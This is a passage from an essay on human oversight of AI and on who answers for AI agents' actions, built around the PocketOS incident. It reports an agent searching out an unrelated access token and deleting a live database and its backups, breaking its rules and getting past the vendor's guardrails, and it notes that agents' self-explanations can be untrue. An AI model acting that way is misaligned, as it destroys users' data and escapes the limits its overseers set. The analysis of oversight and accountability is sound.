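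Gaube and colleagues nevertheless defend human oversight, provided organisations design it as a job in its own right. An organisation must assign and train the overseers and give them time and the power to intervene. Oversight also needs several layers. In their example of a hospital that uses AI to find bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist reviews individual scans, a senior colleague audits the decisions, and a safety officer watches for a gradual decline in the system's performance. They judge the arrangement by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

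This answers part of Green's objection. A radiologist who agrees with the AI on every scan may add nothing that day, but an auditor who compares 5,000 scans with later diagnoses can find an error that no one could have seen in a single image. The Act as adopted also gives overseers some protection that the 2021 proposal lacked, because it requires employers to assign oversight to people with training and real authority. If the AI does harm, an overseer who was given neither can cite that duty in her defence.

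The answer is less convincing on whether anyone will test the overseers. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system effectively, but it doesn't specify how many errors they must catch. Gaube and colleagues want evidence of effectiveness, and Green wants it before an agency may use the system. The defenders and the critic are closer on this point than their conclusions suggest, and differ more over what should happen when the evidence is missing.

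Counting how often an overseer disagrees with the machine would be a poor substitute. According to Green, under British and European data protection guidance, regulators may treat an algorithm's decisions as fully automated if humans agree with it too often. That test would catch some rubber-stamping, but an overseer could pass it by disagreeing at random, which is also the flaw in Douer and Meyer's share. If the dairy required its operator to go and check one alert a day, the needless delays would cost about 20,000 shekels a month, and he would still miss most of the false alerts, each of which costs about 5,000 shekels.

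A deployer could instead test overseers with known errors. Suppose a city uses AI to recommend which benefit claims to refuse, and Marta reviews 120 of these recommendations a day. Once a month her manager mixes in 40 that experienced staff know to be wrong, and makes sure no real claimant is affected. He counts how many she catches, and how many correct recommendations she overturns.

If she catches 35, the city has some evidence that her review works. If she catches five, it knows that she misses seven errors in eight. It could give her fewer cases, or have her form her own view before she sees the recommendation, which can help, according to Green. If neither works, it could stop using the system. If the city does nothing and a family wrongly loses its benefits, Marta has to explain why she approved the refusal, and her manager has to explain why the city kept relying on her approval after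 the test.

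## Managers of AI agents

Marta sees each recommendation before the city acts on it. Someone who gives a task to an AI agent may see nothing until the agent has finished, because it plans its own steps and carries them out with whatever access it has. In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The founder was watching from his computer, but the deletion took only nine seconds.

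### The deletion at PocketOS

The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a post on X the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He had a coding agent working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, which developers use for testing so that their mistakes don't reach customers. The agent was a product of the company Cursor and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, at the time Anthropic's flagship model. The deletion happened in five steps:

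1. The agent met a mismatch in login credentials. Without asking, it set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
2. To do so it needed a token, which works like a password for programs. It searched for one and found it in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
3. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. But it also opened the rest of Railway's API, the channel through which programs send the company commands, and one of those commands deletes volumes.
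4. The agent sent that command. The API did not ask for confirmation, and the volume held the live data that customers were using.
5. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so the command deleted them too.

Aquino (2026) reports in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the volume had the same name in staging and in the live system. When Crane questioned the agent, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

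The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars that the rental firms no longer had a record of. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Railway recovered the missing data, and PocketOS had it back by 30 April, as Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

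### What each company controlled

Four companies had some control over what the agent could do:

| Who | What they controlled | What they have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The agent's task, its project rules, the files it could read, and where the firm kept its backups | Why the agent could reach a working token, and why the newest separate backup was three months old |
| Cursor | The agent's built-in instructions and any technical block on dangerous commands | Why its safeguards did not stop this command |
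| Anthropic | The training of the model | Why the model went beyond its task and broke rules in its instructions |
| Railway | What a token could do, how soon a deletion took effect, and where it stored backups | Why one command could destroy live data and its backups immediately |

Railway's part is the hardest to excuse. Its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent used an old part of the API. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it before the deletion took effect. So Railway already knew that people delete things by accident, and had protected those who used its website. As Abdelwahab acknowledges, agents tend to use the API instead. According to Crane, the day before the deletion, Railway had promoted its service for connecting AI agents.

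Crane bears more responsibility than his post suggests. He wrote that every Railway token has full power over a customer's systems. But Railway described this one as "account-scoped" and promised to make it easier to choose the right scope, which implies that narrower tokens existed. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane complains that this was buried, and he may be right, but some of his customers could not operate without his software, so he had good reason to find out where his only recent backup was.

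Cursor advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop commands from damaging live systems, and Crane had written safety rules into the project, but neither worked. He points out that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team admitted to a serious bug in another safeguard, after an agent kept running commands that its user had told it not to run. Crane should not have relied on written rules if he knew about this before April, and if he didn't know, Cursor had a reason to warn its customers more clearly. He concludes that instructions to a model are only advisory, and that the systems it connects to have to enforce the limits. Knight's $2 million limit had the same weakness, because its software didn't enforce it.

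Crane answered first to the rental firms, working with them through Saturday. In public he mostly explained other companies' failures and left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later article. His post quotes no reply about the deletion from Cursor or Anthropic. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied quickly that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", but more than 30 hours after the deletion the company still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. After recovering it, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions through the API and also delayed the deletion of backups.

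A contract might make the customer responsible for all of this. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined terms of service for AI tools and found that they treat whatever an agent does as an extension of its user's intent, however many steps it took by itself. This matches Köhler's instrument model. The paper finds the model incomplete for agents and proposes that developers record separately who started an action, who approved it, who carried it out and who released the result. At PocketOS, that record would have shown that nobody approved the action. Terms of service also bind only the companies that agree to them, so an agreement between Cursor and PocketOS could not settle what either of them owed to a rental firm.

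### Two hundred tasks a day

The problem in the nine-second case was speed, much as it was at Knight. Agents have added a problem of volume, because a manager may have time to check any single piece of work but not all of it.

Suppose Ines directs 20 agents at an insurance firm, and each finishes ten tasks a day. If she spends three minutes reviewing each task, all 200 will take her ten hours. In practice she might have two hours, which is enough to review 40 of them.

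Suppose also that four of the day's 200 tasks contain a serious error, and that she notices every error in the work she reviews. If she picks tasks at random, her results look like this:

| Tasks reviewed | Time | Errors caught on average, out of four | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 hours | 4 | 100% |
| 100 | 5 hours | 2 | 94% |
| 40 | 2 hours | 0.8 | 59% |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 0.2 | 19% |

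If she checks 40 tasks a day, she has a 99% chance of finding at least one error by the end of a five-day week, so sampling will soon show her that something is wrong with the agents. But she will miss about 16 of that week's 20 errors, and if one of them is a deleted database, learning on Friday that the agents make errors won't undo the deletion.

The manager may also catch fewer errors than the table assumes. Aquino cites a study by Boston Consulting Group and a Boston University professor, which found that managers are less likely to review a document carefully if they believe an "AI employee" produced it. She also cites a Wharton School study in which people tended to accept an AI system's answers with little scrutiny, and with more confidence, even when the answers were wrong. The first finding is a problem for the supervisor model, which compares the machine to a team member to remind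 managers of their duties. If the comparison makes them check less, a firm would do better to call the software a program.

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that once agents produce decisions faster than people can verify them, no one both authorises a decision and understands it. In its view, better models or more automatic tests cannot restore personal responsibility, so an organisation can only slow the agents down, make someone responsible for the output as a whole, or let the system run by itself and accept liability for it.

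The paper is right that Ines cannot understand all 200 results. But someone at her firm chose 20 agents when two hours of review would cover only four. That person can explain the choice, and so can Ines if she accepted the job without objecting. The remedies the paper lists are decisions that people make, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that responsibility becomes "structurally undefined".

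*Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) describes the mismatch as one of speed. It draws on Norbert Wiener's work on cybernetics, which holds that feedback controls a system only if the response comes in time. It argues that fixed rules fail too, because a rule written in 2024 cannot anticipate what an agent will decide in 2026. That is true of rules that try to list an agent's decisions, but Railway's 48-hour delay postpones the damage without slowing the agent, regardless of what the agent decides or why.

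Stuff (2026) observes that in many organisations people are "in the loop" only after the software has acted, so they correct mistakes rather than supervise. With a delay like this, someone who notices the deletion on Saturday morning can still stop it if it has not yet taken effect.

Ines could therefore spend most of her two hours on the actions that nobody can undo. If the agents propose ten of these a day and she gives each one ten minutes, she has 20 minutes left to sample the rest. But she has to sort the work by action rather than by task. PocketOS's agent had a routine job in a test environment, which any sensible manager would have rated low-risk. If a firm wants her to approve each deletion, it has to block the deletions she hasn't approved.

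### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

Other people have to answer for AI without directing it at all. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who had used an AI system regularly for at least three months. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half at the person's workplace, and included a demonstration of the system. The researchers then compared who made each decision, who could contest it and who had to explain it. They found three arrangements:

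| The AI's role | Workers | Who or what decides | What the worker has to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Six doctors | The doctor | Her own decision |
| Arbiter | Five bank staff | The software approves or refuses a loan | The software's decision, to the customer |
| Manager | Five people in jobs from chain crew to recruitment | The software sets the expected choice | Any departure from it |

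The bank staff were in the worst position. When customers are refused a loan and want to know why, one said, "they're asking me," not the system. Another could only apologise when one customer was approved and another in a very similar situation was refused. Two branch managers thought the software had misjudged customers who had gone bankrupt because of medical costs or a natural disaster, but they could do little to add the missing facts or change the result. Lee and colleagues call this accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers remain accountable for outcomes they no longer decide.

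Under the supervisor model, these employees owe the customer less than their employers seem to expect. A loan officer who can neither change the decision nor see the reasons for it should tell the customer what she knows and admit when she doesn't have an answer. The bank's managers owe the customer the justification, because they chose the software. If they give the loan officer no reasons and no way to send a case back, they are making her a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system she has little control over.

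The study is small, and it cannot separate the effect of a role from that of the job because each role comes from a single line of work. None of the 16 directed a team of agents, but the third group's experience is relevant to Ines's problem. A recruiting director said that people usually follow the AI's recommendation, and that anyone who disagrees has to explain why to the team. If Ines can approve a task with one click but has to write a justification to reject it, she will be tempted to approve whenever she is short of time.

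*The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a longer field study that found the same pressure. Anne-Sophie Mayer and colleagues followed workers in banking, recruitment and biotechnology over several years. When employees could not keep learning from the people to whom they explained the AI's decisions, the duty to explain those decisions tended to become pressure to accept them.

### One name for every decision

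The chain is longer when agents pass work to one another. SmarterArticles also describes a conceptual framework in the journal *Digital Society* for a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility is gradually lost over the steps of an agent's workflow. Suppose one agent plans a company's sales conference, a second looks up flights, and a third buys the tickets once a clerk approves. The first agent gets the date wrong, and the clerk sees a request for 40 tickets at a fair price and approves it.

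The handoffs have left the clerk with no way to spot the wrong date, so she deserves little blame. But the person who designed the workflow decided what she would see, and could have shown her the original request next to the tickets. Passing work from one program to another can reduce the responsibility of the person nearest the end, but it doesn't reduce the total.

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked an international panel whether "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail". Of the 29 experts who replied, 55% agreed, 17% strongly agreed, 10% were neutral, and 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed.

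The result reflects the opinions of a small group of specialists, and no one has tested the prediction. The statement also has two meanings. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore, a panellist quoted by SmarterArticles, pointed out that a machine can be autonomous in the engineering sense without being morally or legally autonomous. A firm has to treat its agents as autonomous in the engineering sense, or it will give them access tokens they should not have. It makes a mistake only if it also holds the agents answerable. Executives may already be making that mistake. In an earlier survey reported by BCG (2025), 69% agreed that "holding agentic AI accountable" requires new approaches to management.

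The article on the panel, by Elizabeth Renieris and colleagues, recommends both naming a human who is accountable for every decision and governing the whole system, including the developers and the company that uses it. According to SmarterArticles, these recommendations are in tension because putting a name on a form is easier than building a system of shared responsibility. The named person can't understand every task at 200 tasks a day, but the first recommendation is still feasible if, like the manager of Knight's trading software, she answers for the controls and for finding out what went wrong.

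Even deciding whom to name as responsible can be hard. James Cook of IBM gave Aquino the example of an agent that responds to an employee's question about parental leave by explaining the policy, checking her eligibility, suggesting a plan and filing the request. If it gets something wrong, the responsible department could be human resources, IT, compliance or whoever owns the leave process. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, has published a framework that divides AI systems into five layers and assigns exactly one responsible party to each component. This would help in Cook's example, but less in the PocketOS case, where the damage happened because PocketOS had left a token in a file and Railway had given that token too much power. Someone also has to be responsible for checking how the components work together.

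### An agent that can apologise

In 2017, Nyholm denied machines the highest level of agency partly because they could not discuss their reasons. At the time, nobody could ask a self-driving car why it had pulled out. When Crane asked the Cursor agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user had not requested, and stated that it should have asked him first or found a harmless solution. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that in September another coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. If a responsible agent only has to respond to criticism by citing principles, these agents seem to qualify.

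Such explanations may not be true. The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, advised caution because some of the details came from the chatbot itself. A language model can use the record of its commands to write a plausible explanation, whether or not it describes what produced them. But people also misreport their own motives, sometimes sincerely, and we still hold them responsible. An unreliable explanation is a reason to check the logs, but it doesn't establish what kind of agent gave it.

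Under Nyholm's test, a responsible agent must be able to explain its conduct and change it on the basis of principles. According to Crane, the agent's instructions already included the rule against destructive commands, which it broke and later cited. One lapse proves little, since people break rules they believe in. How the agent behaves next time is better evidence, but its next session starts with no record of the criticism unless someone saves it in the agent's instructions or memory. There is no sign that Crane's complaint changed the agent, though it did lead Railway to change its API.

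We could test whether an agent responds to the principle behind a criticism. Its manager could criticise it for deleting a volume without permission, and a month later give it an unrelated job in which the quickest fix is to email every customer. If the agent reliably asked first because neither action can be undone, even when its user was in a hurry, it would be responding to the principle. It would then have much of what Nyholm asks for, and nothing about software rules out such an agent.

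The agent would still lack the equal footing that Nyholm's responsible agents have with one another. When Crane answered to the rental firms, he also took on the work of putting things right, which took up his Saturday. The agent's apology did not commit it to anything. It had no money or time of its own to give up, and no standing with the rental firms to lose. Future agents may have these things, but until then an agent's apology is useful mainly as a clue for the people who have to make the repairs.

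Companies also have a good practical reason not to describe AI agents as moral agents too soon. According to an essay on AIhub, mistaking functional independence for moral agency gives people a way to deflect responsibility. However, this risk isn't evidence about whether the agents are moral agents.

Whether an AI agent is responsible for its actions matters less to Crane's position than it may seem. An adult employee is a responsible agent, but if her manager leaves the master key where she can find it on her first day, he still has to explain why. If AI agents became responsible, some of the blame might move to them, and Nyholm's comparison with a child who robs a bank would no longer fit. But the manager would still be answerable for the agent's task, its access and the backups.

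### What California's AB 316 settles

A California statute, AB 316, bars defendants from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused harm autonomously. It has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to people and companies sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used. Defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others.

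Suppose a car rental firm in Sacramento sues PocketOS over the business it lost that Saturday. Under AB 316, PocketOS could not argue in its defence that the agent had acted on its own initiative, although Crane emphasises this in the post. It could argue that nobody would expect a token for web domains to allow the deletion of a database, and that Railway and Cursor were at fault. The rental firm would still have to show that PocketOS broke a duty or a contract. Its loss was purely financial, and California often does not allow compensation for such losses in negligence, so the firm might have to rely on the contract.

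The statute therefore does not make the user strictly liable, and it does not rank the companies. A court might divide the fault among the user and the companies, as the Florida jury did between McGee and Tesla. It is unclear whether the statute covers Railway in a case like this, since Railway only received the agent's command. But Railway would gain little by blaming the agent, because the complaint against Railway concerns its own API.

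AB 316 covers developers, so Anthropic could not use the excuse either. A plaintiff would still have to prove that the model was defective or that Anthropic had been careless in making it, and Anthropic would hold most of the evidence. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in liability for agents remain, especially for model developers. Research ICT Africa's *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* proposes three measures that are not in AB 316: changing liability rules so that service providers, who are often best able to pay, can be held liable; requiring that people be able to interrupt an agent; and introducing codes for tracing failures that several systems share.

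AB 316 keeps foreseeability as a defence, so a defendant can still argue a weaker form of Matthias's point, that she could not have predicted what the agent would do. But courts in negligence cases usually ask whether she could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. In April 2026, Crane could say that he had not expected an agent to search for a token in an unrelated file. A manager who leaves a token with the same powers within an agent's reach today will find that harder to say, because Crane's post describes what can happen.
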